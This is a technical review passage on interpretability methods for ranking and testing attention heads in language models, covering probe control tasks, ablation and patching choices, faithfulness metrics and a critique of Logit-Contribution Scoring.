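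Ablation gives better evidence of what a model uses. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 heads of a gene-activity model by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes. Removing the top 50 heads barely changed the model's score at predicting the effects of altering genes (0.704 before, 0.701 after, p = 0.10). Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. The ranking used attention weights rather than trained probes, but it has the same weakness as a probe ranking, because a head can rank high for matching known labels even if the model doesn't use the match.

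### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training data, a probe that recognises the word can label it a verb without reading any grammar from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can achieve in this way. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They then defined

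$$\text{selectivity} = \text{task accuracy} - \text{control-task accuracy}.$$

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe on its first layer reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have got most of its score by memorising, even though the two probes had nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

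*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the linear probes on heads with small neural networks, arguing that more accurate probes lead to a better choice of heads. More powerful probes call for caution, however, because part of any gain in accuracy may come from the probe itself rather than the head.

Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. The ranking of two attention heads could reverse for the same reason.

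The researcher could build a control for the country probe by giving each answer a fixed random label, such as 1 for "France" and 0 for "Japan". This works only if the same answers occur in both training and validation. If no answer occurs in both, control accuracy will be about 50 per cent for every head, and ranking by selectivity will give nearly the same order as ranking by accuracy. In that case, splitting the data by answer is a simpler way to guard against the probe memorising answers.

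#### Random words and random labels for heads

*Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2023 short paper) adapts control tasks to rankings of heads. It ranks the 144 heads in each of BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read text in both directions, by how well each head links grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. The paper calls its four ranking methods "probes", though none of them trains a classifier. Two use attention directly, and the other two mask a word and record which other word's attention changes most.

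They worried that some heads only link words that often occur together. Their first control, random word substitution, makes a sentence ungrammatical by changing a word's form, for example from "introduced" to "introduction". Their second, random label matching, pairs a word with an unrelated word from the same sentence and labels the pair as related. They lowered the rank of heads that scored well on these controls.

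The new rankings depended less on the choice of sentences. Rankings from subsets that differed in sentence length, number of clauses and distance between the words had rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 without controls, 0.51 to 0.60 with a control like Hewitt and Liang's, and 0.75 to 0.96 with both new controls. The top five heads also did better on word pairs that rarely occur together, by an average of 9.2 percentage points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa.

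The test on rare pairs is the most convincing, because it uses correct grammatical relations that the controls did not directly reward. Ma and colleagues also found that different methods agreed more with each other under the controls, but some of that agreement may come from applying the same correction to each method. They did not ablate any heads, and they tested only five relations in English.

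#### What followed

Other researchers had already questioned how control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, which makes the control unnaturally simple and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on the control, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. A model's activations contain the identity of each word, so success on the control need not come from the probe alone.

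*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The labels take more bits if a probe needs many examples to learn the property, even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied Hewitt and Liang's version to part-of-speech tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cautions that when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether a probe relied on spurious features.

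More recent work uses a control that targets a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

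The same approach works for the country probe. If many questions begin "Which country", the researcher can shuffle labels among questions with the same opening words. If the probe does equally well on the shuffled labels, it may only be detecting the wording.

### Ranking heads by their causal effect

The simplest way to rank heads causally is to remove one at a time and record the change in the model's score for the right answer. Michel and colleagues did this in 2019, and Kadem and Zheng write that head ablation has become essential for separating heads that drive behaviour from those that merely correlate with it.

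Zeroing a head is easy to implement wrongly. In many models, the code joins the 128 numbers from each head into one long vector before $W_O$ mixes them. Zeroing a head's slice removes only that head if it is done before $W_O$, but afterwards the same slice contains a bit of every head in the layer. Huang compared the two versions on GPT-2 Small and found almost no correlation between their per-head effects ($r = 0.057$) and no overlap between their top five heads. The correct version gave a very stable ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the prompts used for selection and held-out prompts.

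Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give an example that suits the country task. The normal prompt has Barcelona as the city and Spain as the country to complete, while the other has Beijing and China. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of "Spain", the effect of head $i$ is

$$I_i = \mathcal{L}(\text{normal run with } h_i \text{ replaced by } h_i') - \mathcal{L}(\text{normal run}),$$

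where $h_i'$ is the head's output on the Beijing prompt. A positive effect means that the replacement made "Spain" less likely.

The second prompt determines what the ranking measures. If both prompts call for a country, a head that promotes countries in general has the same output on both, so swapping its outputs changes nothing, whereas zeroing it might make the model's performance much worse. To find such heads by swapping outputs, researchers should use a second prompt that calls for something other than a country.

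Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting a head's normal output into a disrupted run to see what it restores. This can rank heads differently from ablation. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In that model, one head position had its largest ablation effect in layer 0 but its largest patching effect in layer 6.

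#### Estimating the effects with gradients

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to a head's output gives the effect of a very small change, and the method assumes that a full replacement has a proportional effect:

$$\hat I_i = (h_i' - h_i)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}.$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many heads there are. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which it misses important components. In the first, an attention weight is close to its maximum, so a small change to a query or key has almost no effect but a full replacement would have a large one. In the second, effects nearly cancel. Suppose replacing a head directly lowers the answer's score by 5, but later heads restore 4, for a true loss of 1. If the gradient overestimates the restored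 part by a quarter, the estimated effect is zero.

The corrected method, AtP*, addresses the first problem by recalculating the attention weights, and the second by repeating the backward pass, blocking one layer's gradients each time. The second correction is less useful when averaging over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

For whole heads, the plain estimate can be very accurate. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with exact patching on Llama-3.1-70B, and the two methods shared 95 per cent of their top 20 heads. But accuracy varies by model and task, and the errors may not average out. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured how far the estimates were off on a few earlier prompts and used those measurements to correct the estimates.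 The correction reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52 per cent on the John-and-Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B.

They project that, in the cases where the correction helps, it saves more computation than it uses only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For smaller comparisons, they recommend running exact patching on the heads with the largest estimates, as Kramár and colleagues also do.

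#### Costs for 1,024 heads

The table shows the compute needed to rank all the heads in the running example with 100 prompts or prompt pairs. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, the usual approximation.

| Ranking | Passes per prompt or pair | Total in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 1 forward | 100, plus fitting 1,024 small classifiers |
| Ablating each head | 1,025 forward | 102,500 |
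| Activation patching | 1,026 forward | 102,600 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 400 |
| Attribution patching, then exact patching of the top 50 | 52 forward, 1 backward | 5,400 |

Probes usually need far more than 100 labelled examples, but they remain cheap.

Exact ablation takes less time than it may appear from the table. On prompts of 50 tokens, 102,500 passes through a model of 7 billion parameters take about $7 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or 12 minutes on hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. On prompts of 10,000 tokens, the same ranking would take at least 40 hours, which makes the gradient estimate much more attractive. The gradient estimate is also the practical choice for scoring heads separately at each position, because that multiplies the number of interventions by the number of tokens.

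### A strong reference point, but not an upper bound

A ranking based on ablation has an advantage in a comparison that judges methods by ablation. If it uses the same ablation and metric as the test, and enough selection prompts from the same source as the test prompts, its top head is by definition the one whose removal does the most damage. Another method could pick a better single head only if the selection sample was too small or unrepresentative. The ablation ranking, like any other, must use only selection data.

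This makes the ranking useful for judging a method that needs less compute. Suppose ablating SOMP's top 8 heads lowers accuracy by 0.30. If ablating the top 8 from the single-head ablation ranking lowers it by 0.33, SOMP has found heads that matter nearly as much, without needing interventions on the model to select them. If ablating those heads lowers it by 0.70, SOMP has missed more than half of the achievable drop, even if its heads matter far more than random ones.

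*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* shows how much the effect of removing heads can depend on how they are ranked. Removing heads from Llama-3.1-70B in order of their patching scores reduced accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions from 71.5 per cent to below the chance level of 25 per cent after 125 heads, or 2.4 per cent of the total. Removing them in order of how closely their activity resembled recordings from human brains had about the same effect on accuracy as removing random heads.

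When $k$ is greater than 1, the $k$ heads that rank highest individually may not be the best set. Suppose heads A and B do the same job, so that removing either one alone has no effect but removing both lowers accuracy by 0.60. Heads C and D each lower it by 0.10. A single-head ranking puts C and D first, although A and B matter far more as a pair. Choosing heads one at a time, and rescoring the rest after each removal, would also start with C and D. Testing every pair would find A and B, but it would take 523,776 runs per prompt, and testing every set of 8 would take about $3 \times 10^{19}$.

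*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests four heads in the first layer of a model that scores 0.843 on its task. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596. These losses add up to 0.366, but removing all four together lowered accuracy by 0.692, to 0.151. Removing only the weakest of the four lowered accuracy no more than removing a random set of first-layer heads, so a single-head ranking could easily have left it out. The single-head and full-group results do not show whether that head was needed, since the other three might have been enough.

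Better estimates of single-head effects do not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that knowing the effects of separate components accurately does not guarantee knowing what happens when a researcher intervenes on them together. A method that beats the single-head ranking at $k = 8$ may therefore have found a real combined effect, and the researcher should check the result on fresh prompts before attributing it to chance.

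### Lenses, probes and prompting as ways to control a model

Some papers also claim that their method can control what a model writes. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested how well the Logit Lens, the Tuned Lens, sparse autoencoders and linear probes do this. Their baselines were prompting and steering vectors, where a steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of sentences. They edited the residual stream, not individual heads, so their results concern ways of reading and writing concepts and do not rank head-selection methods.

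They tested GPT-2 Small, Gemma2-2B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, with 210 open-ended prompts. To edit with a lens, they converted activations into token scores, raised the score of the topic's token, and converted the result back with an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix.

Their first metric, intervention success rate, is the share of outputs that mention the topic. They compared methods at the same edit size, measured by how far the edit moved the activation relative to its original length. Their second metric, the coherence-intervention tradeoff, measures how coherent the text is at each success rate. Llama3.1-8B rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model generated the text.

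The two lenses generally did best among the interpretability methods, with success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while coherence stayed within one point of the unedited model's average. One exception was a dictionary trained with labels, available only for Gemma2-2B, which competed with them. Simply asking the model to write about the topic beat every interpretability method on the tradeoff. (They did not try this on GPT-2 Small, which cannot follow instructions.)

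The probes reached 100 per cent accuracy on both training and test data for every model and topic, yet edits made with them had to be much larger than edits made with the lenses to have a reasonable effect. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes learned accidental differences between the sentences with and without the topic. Accuracy also could not rank heads that all reached 100 per cent, since they would tie.

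Li and colleagues had seen something similar with heads. Moving activations along the probe's own weights raised LLaMA-7B's truthfulness score by 4.3 percentage points, while the direction used in their main edit raised it by 11.8. A direction that separates two classes well is not necessarily good for changing the output. In a separate test using 5 per cent of the questions, the model scored 49.5 per cent with example answers in the prompt and 43.5 per cent with edited heads.

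Bhalla and colleagues' test favours the lenses, because each topic is a word or phrase and success means that this word or phrase appears in the output. No interpretability method worked consistently across models on religion, gendered language and French, and the Logit Lens could not be used for French. The advantage of prompting is better supported. Bhalla and colleagues note that AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of steering methods, produced similar results.

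### Which baseline suits which claim

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| This head writes country names | The Logit Lens, with a trained lens for earlier layers |
| This head's output contains information about countries | A linear probe, with a control for memorisation or wording |
| The model needs these heads to answer country questions | Single-head ablation or patching, computed on the selection data |
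| Editing these heads controls whether the model mentions countries | A steering vector and a plain prompt |

Wang and Veitch showed that an edit can succeed at heads with no special role, so a steering baseline cannot support the claim that a model depends on particular heads. A probe is also a weak baseline for that claim, but it is worth including when a method uses labels, because it shows whether the method extracts more from them than a simple classifier does.

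The comparison by Basile and colleagues would benefit most from an ablation ranking for the country questions. This ranking could use the same training questions as SOMP, and most research teams could easily run it.

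## Measuring the effect of intervening on chosen heads

The usual way to test each method's top-k set is to change the outputs of those heads and measure the effect on the model's answers. Papers often describe this simply as ablating the heads, but researchers can replace a head's output with several things and score the answers in several ways. These choices can change which method appears best.

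### Five ways to change a head's output

Let $h$ be a head's output at one position in one prompt, $\mu$ the average of $h$ over a set of similar prompts, and $V$ the average squared distance of $h$ from $\mu$. The table shows how much each intervention changes the residual stream. In the example, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 9$ and $V = 1$, so the head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt.

| Intervention | The output becomes | Average squared change | Example |
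|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V$ | 10 |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | $V$ | 1 |
| Resampled ablation | $h'$, from another random prompt | $2V$ | 2 |
| Sign inversion | $-h$ | $4(\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V)$ | 40 |
| Amplification by 5 | $5h$ | $16(\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V)$ | 160 |

Setting a head's output to zero (zero ablation) may not be neutral, because the model never ran without the head during training, and later layers may depend on the part of its output that hardly varies. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even an irrelevant head can give later components unusual inputs. In its experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

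Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output, on the assumption that the researcher isn't interested in it. Kadem and Zheng consider it only a partial remedy for unusual activations. The average can be a vector that the head never writes. For example, if a head writes "France" on half of the prompts and "Japan" on the other half, its average output promotes both at half strength.

Resampled ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt. The replacement is normal for that head but may conflict with the rest of the residual stream. If one head writes "Japan" while the others write "France", for example, later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training.

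Sign inversion and amplification rescale the head's output instead of removing it. They rely on the assumption that the head's effect is roughly proportional to its output, so that pushing the residual stream the opposite way, or further the same way, reveals what the head does. If the head's output is $h$, both $-h$ and $5h$ can lie far outside its normal range.

The prompts used for the average matter as much as the type of ablation. Suppose a head writes the same "answer with a country" signal on every country question and nothing on other questions. An average over country questions contains the whole signal, so mean ablation leaves the head's contribution to those questions unchanged. Averaging over an equal mix of country and other questions removes half the signal, and averaging over only the other questions removes all of it.

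#### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an ablation can harm a model. It deletes what the head had computed about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

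$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, h \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model departs from it. No constant carries any information about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from any other constant to spoofing.

On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, the loss from this optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the loss from resampled ablation. If the argument for optimal ablation is right, most of the damage that the standard methods measure comes from the misleading values they insert.

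The choice of ablation method also affects which components look important. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which leaves most of the prompt intact. The ranking from zero ablation correlated with this reference at 0.59, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resampled ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

An optimal constant can still carry information about the task, such as the fact that the answer is always a name, so a head that supplies only this fact would look unimportant. Finding the constants is also slow. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, starts from the mean and trains for up to 1,000 steps per component, which could take about a million steps for 1,024 heads. Mean ablation is a reasonable default for comparing top-k sets, with zero ablation as a check.

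### Why sign inversion favours large heads

Flipping the sign of a head's output $h$ changes the residual stream by $-h - h = -2h$. A head that added 1.3 to the logit of the right answer then subtracts 1.3, so its direct effect falls by 2.6. Flipping the sign can therefore make the model miss an answer that it could have produced without the head.

Two heads can each add 1 to the country logits but have very different outputs. Head A's output has length 1 and points entirely in the country direction. Head B's output has length 10, with a component of only 1 in that direction. Inverting either head lowers the country logits by 2, but inverting head B also moves the stream by almost 20 in directions unrelated to countries. This can disrupt later layers enough to cause more wrong answers. SOMP would prefer head A, because countries explain all of its output and only 1 per cent of head B's. But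 a test that counted only wrong answers to country questions could make a method that picks heads like B look better.

Researchers can check for this bias with little extra work. They can report the average length of the change from inverting each method's top-k heads, and repeat the test with mean ablation. They can also add a random vector of length $2\lVert h\rVert$ at each selected head. If this does nearly as much damage as inversion, the size of the disturbance explains most of the result.

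Inversion and amplification are better suited to testing claims about control. Inverting eight heads is the right way to test a claim that doing so makes a model less toxic. Testing whether the model needs those heads requires ablation.

### Accuracy, logits and generated text

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it shows an effect only when the answer changes. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, also shows smaller effects. Methods can rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

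Suppose the logit difference is 5 on each of 100 questions, and the model answers all of them correctly. Ablating the heads chosen by method A lowers the difference to 1 on every question. Ablating those chosen by method B lowers it to −1 on 10 questions and leaves the other 90 unchanged. Method B's heads then appear more important by accuracy (0.90 after ablation, against 1.00 for method A), but method A's appear more important by average logit difference (1.0 against 4.4). Reporting only one measure would hide the fact that method A's heads contribute to every answer while method B's are decisive for a few.

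The logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. If the model switches from "France" to "Spain" and the researcher compares "France" with "Japan", the measure may barely change. It also ignores effects that raise or lower both logits equally. This is often an advantage, but it makes a head that promotes all countries seem to do nothing.

Generated text is closest to what a user would see, but automatic scores can hide the type of failure. A model that answers "Lyon" instead of "France" gets zero, and so does one that repeats "the" fifty times. Reading a sample of wrong answers helps distinguish lost knowledge from broken text. For question answering, accuracy or a text score is a reasonable main measure, and the logit difference is a more sensitive second one.

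### How circuit scores shift with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a whole unit or a single connection
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a disrupted one
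- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They examined seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for the John-and-Mary task. The original test replaced the heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. It scored the circuit by the percentage of the logit difference that remained:

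$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}]}{\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}]},$$

where $F$ stands for the logits of the ablated model and $M$ for those of the full model. Wang and colleagues had reported 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the score moved with almost every detail.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
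| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100 per cent at the circuit's own token positions |
| Use resampled outputs instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

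A circuit's score can depend on whether the logit differences are averaged before calculating a percentage or a percentage is calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 89 per cent. Calculating the percentages first gives 75 and 200, which average to 138 per cent. Prompts on which the full model is nearly undecided have tiny denominators, so they can dominate the second average. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts also covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

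Miller and colleagues argue that this is more than noise, because the ablation partly defines the task. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact. An earlier evaluation tested three algorithms based on resampling but counted this connection as part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit and made all three algorithms score connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

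One recommendation for GPT-2 Small is to use zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the answer a name, and mean ablation if it should include only those that choose between names. The same distinction applies to country heads, so a paper needs to state whether its target is heads that make the answer a country or heads that select the right country.

It is less clear how far these findings carry over to head rankings. The test of the John-and-Mary circuit ablated everything outside the circuit, while a comparison of rankings usually ablates a small top-k set and leaves the rest of the model alone. Li and Subramani (2026) tested something closer to the second case in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, and ablated them with zeros and with averages. Across 180 combinations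 of model, circuit and test task, the accuracy drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.97.

This is reassuring, but MLPs made up a large part of their circuits, and over 90 per cent of some. In CircuitKIT, by contrast, switching from replacement activations to zeros reversed the ranking of two algorithms. That test also ablated everything outside the circuit. Since mean and zero ablation use the same code, running both to check whether the ranking of the methods holds takes little extra work.

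### Side effects and the choice of k

Any intervention will damage the target task if it is strong enough. A report therefore needs to give the effect on other tasks and on the model's general quality at every value of k. The numbers below are made-up results for a method that selects country heads. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Heads ablated | Country questions | Other questions | Perplexity | Dissociation score |
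|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 8.1 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 8.4 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 14.9 | 0.40 |

The result for 16 heads is better evidence of specificity than the result for 32, because intervening on 32 heads makes the model worse at everything. A paper that reported only the country questions would probably present the result for 32 heads, where the drop is largest.

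The last column uses a formula from Gema and colleagues, who subtract the relative drop on control tasks from the relative drop on the target:

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}.$$

Here $R$ is performance on the target task, $P$ is performance on the control tasks, and the subscript 0 marks the unaltered model. A score of 1 means that the intervention eliminated the target ability and left the others intact. A score of 0 can mean that the intervention had no effect or that it eliminated both abilities, so papers should report the two drops alongside the score. Researchers who report only the highest score along the curve should choose that k on validation data, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

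The dissociation score can also mislead because it compares the effects of intervening on one set of heads across two kinds of task, and one task may be more fragile than the other. If country questions are harder than the control questions, almost any damage to the model will look specific to countries.

Li and Subramani avoid this problem by testing several sets of heads and MLPs on the same task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B. With $n$ tasks, their specificity gap is

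$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

The gap is large only if removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task more than removing the other tasks' circuits does. Measuring it requires selecting heads for each of several tasks, much like the control that selects heads for an unrelated word list.

Their results were poor for circuits made of heads and MLPs. The average gaps were only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, the two gradient-based methods they used to find the circuits. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. On most tasks, the circuits of heads and MLPs had still done clearly more damage than random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLPs, so a test against random sets alone would have suggested that the methods had succeeded.

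The choice of method affected the contents of a circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, whereas the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of 0.23.

These results apply less directly to a comparison of heads alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. The other three were heads, and one of them attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Rankings that exclude MLPs might be more task-specific, but this would have to be tested separately.

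### Logit-Contribution Scoring as a worked case

Gema and colleagues' paper is a useful model for an intervention study because it reports a full curve, control tasks and several checks on its own explanation. It also has some gaps that are easy to miss.

#### The score

Each trial hides one relevant sentence of $n$ tokens, the needle, in a long text of $N$ tokens. When the model generates a correct answer token $y$ at step $t$, the head's contribution from source position $j$ is $\phi_{t,j} = u_y^\top(\alpha_{t,j} W_O v_j)$, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

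The method adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would contribute:

$$s_t = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}.$$

A head's final score is the average of $s_t$ over all correct answer tokens, counting only trials in which the model's answer contained more than half of the correct one. In the paper's illustrative example, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the rest of the text contributes 58.3. Rescaling the 58.3 to 12 tokens gives 0.23, and subtracting that from 4.7 gives an $s_t$ of about 4.5. The subtraction cancels anything the head adds evenly from all positions, such as a general preference for common words.

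#### The ablation curve

Gema and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B), two of Gemma-3 (12B and 27B) and OLMo-3.1-32B. They selected heads on NoLiMa trials with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, then ablated up to 50 heads and measured ROUGE-L on 800 held-out trials.

They call their intervention mean ablation, but it replaces the head's query with an average query and leaves its output free to vary. The head can no longer adjust where it attends to suit the question, though it still writes a mixture of whatever it attends to. (An appendix describes setting the queries to zero instead, which would spread attention evenly over the text.) The experiment therefore tests whether the model needs these heads to attend to the right place, and its results aren't directly comparable with those from studies that zero or flip a head's output.

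For Qwen3-8B, the paper gives these values of ROUGE-L for the new method and for the older, attention-based detector.

| Heads ablated | Logit-Contribution Scoring | Older detector, copying task | Older detector, NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

Intervening on random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402 at every k. Intervening on 5 heads chosen by the new method lowered the score by a fifth, while doing the same with either version of the older method did not lower it. Gema and colleagues interpret the rise to 0.428 as a sign that the older detector picks irrelevant heads on NoLiMa. The rise may also be due to chance, since the standard error of an average over 800 trials can be as large as 0.018, but the gap at 50 heads is far too large for chance to explain.

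With 50 heads ablated, ROUGE-L was near zero in five of the six models and about 0.08 in Qwen3-32B. But 50 heads are 4.3 per cent of all heads in Qwen3-8B and 1.2 per cent in Qwen3-32B, which has 4,096. Plotting ROUGE-L against the share of heads ablated, as well as the number, would make models of different sizes easier to compare.

#### The attention-only variant

The variant that uses the attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ in place of $\phi_{t,j}$ still compares the needle with the rest of the text but leaves out what the head writes.

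Ablating the heads chosen by the full score did more damage than ablating those chosen by the variant on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-32B, ablating 50 heads left ROUGE-L at 0.077 with the full score and 0.346 with the variant. The two were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and the variant's heads did more damage on Gemma-3-27B with both 20 and 50 heads ablated. Gema and colleagues conclude that looking at what heads write mainly makes the method more reliable across models, which seems a fair reading of these results.

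They also tried to explain the loss. The full score counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so they corrected it with a Tuned Lens, which accounts for some of what later layers do. On Gemma-3-27B, the corrected score nearly matched the attention variant when they ablated many heads. When they ablated few, the heads chosen by the uncorrected score did the most damage of the three. The best method on this model therefore depends on k, and testing only one value of k would not have shown this.

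#### The bottom-ranked heads

Gema and colleagues tested whether their result was circular, meaning that ablation merely lowered the logit that the method selects for. They ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the right answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. Ablating up to 50 of these heads left ROUGE-L near its normal level in every model, as ablating random heads did, and they interpret this as ruling out the circular explanation.

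The formula gives reason to doubt this. With a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000, the method divides contributions from the rest of the text by 249. For a head to score −2 through those contributions alone, they would have to add about 498 to the answer's logit. A head could get the same score much more easily by lowering the logit by 2 when it reads the needle. The paper's derivations confirm that heads that suppress the answer can receive negative scores. If the bottom-ranked heads are mostly of this kind, removing them should leave the answer intact or even help it, which the circular explanation also predicts.

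A stricter control would use heads that match the top-ranked heads in total contribution, but with a large positive contribution from outside the needle and almost none from inside it. The attention-only variant already partly guards against a purely mechanical effect, because it never uses the answer's logit. Intervening on the heads it chose did at least comparable damage on Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, so a purely mechanical effect cannot explain all of the results.

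#### Specificity

For the dissociation score, Gema and colleagues used three kinds of control question that need no supporting text: which country a city belongs to, popular trivia, and simple addition and subtraction. Performance on these stayed near normal, and their method reached the highest peak score in all six models. Intervening on the older detector's heads damaged the target task less, so part of this advantage comes from a larger effect on the target rather than better protection of the control tasks.

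The control questions are also short, while NoLiMa's texts are thousands of tokens long. Heads that help the model handle long texts in general would therefore look specific to retrieval. A simple fix would be to put the same city and arithmetic questions after an unrelated 3,000-token text.

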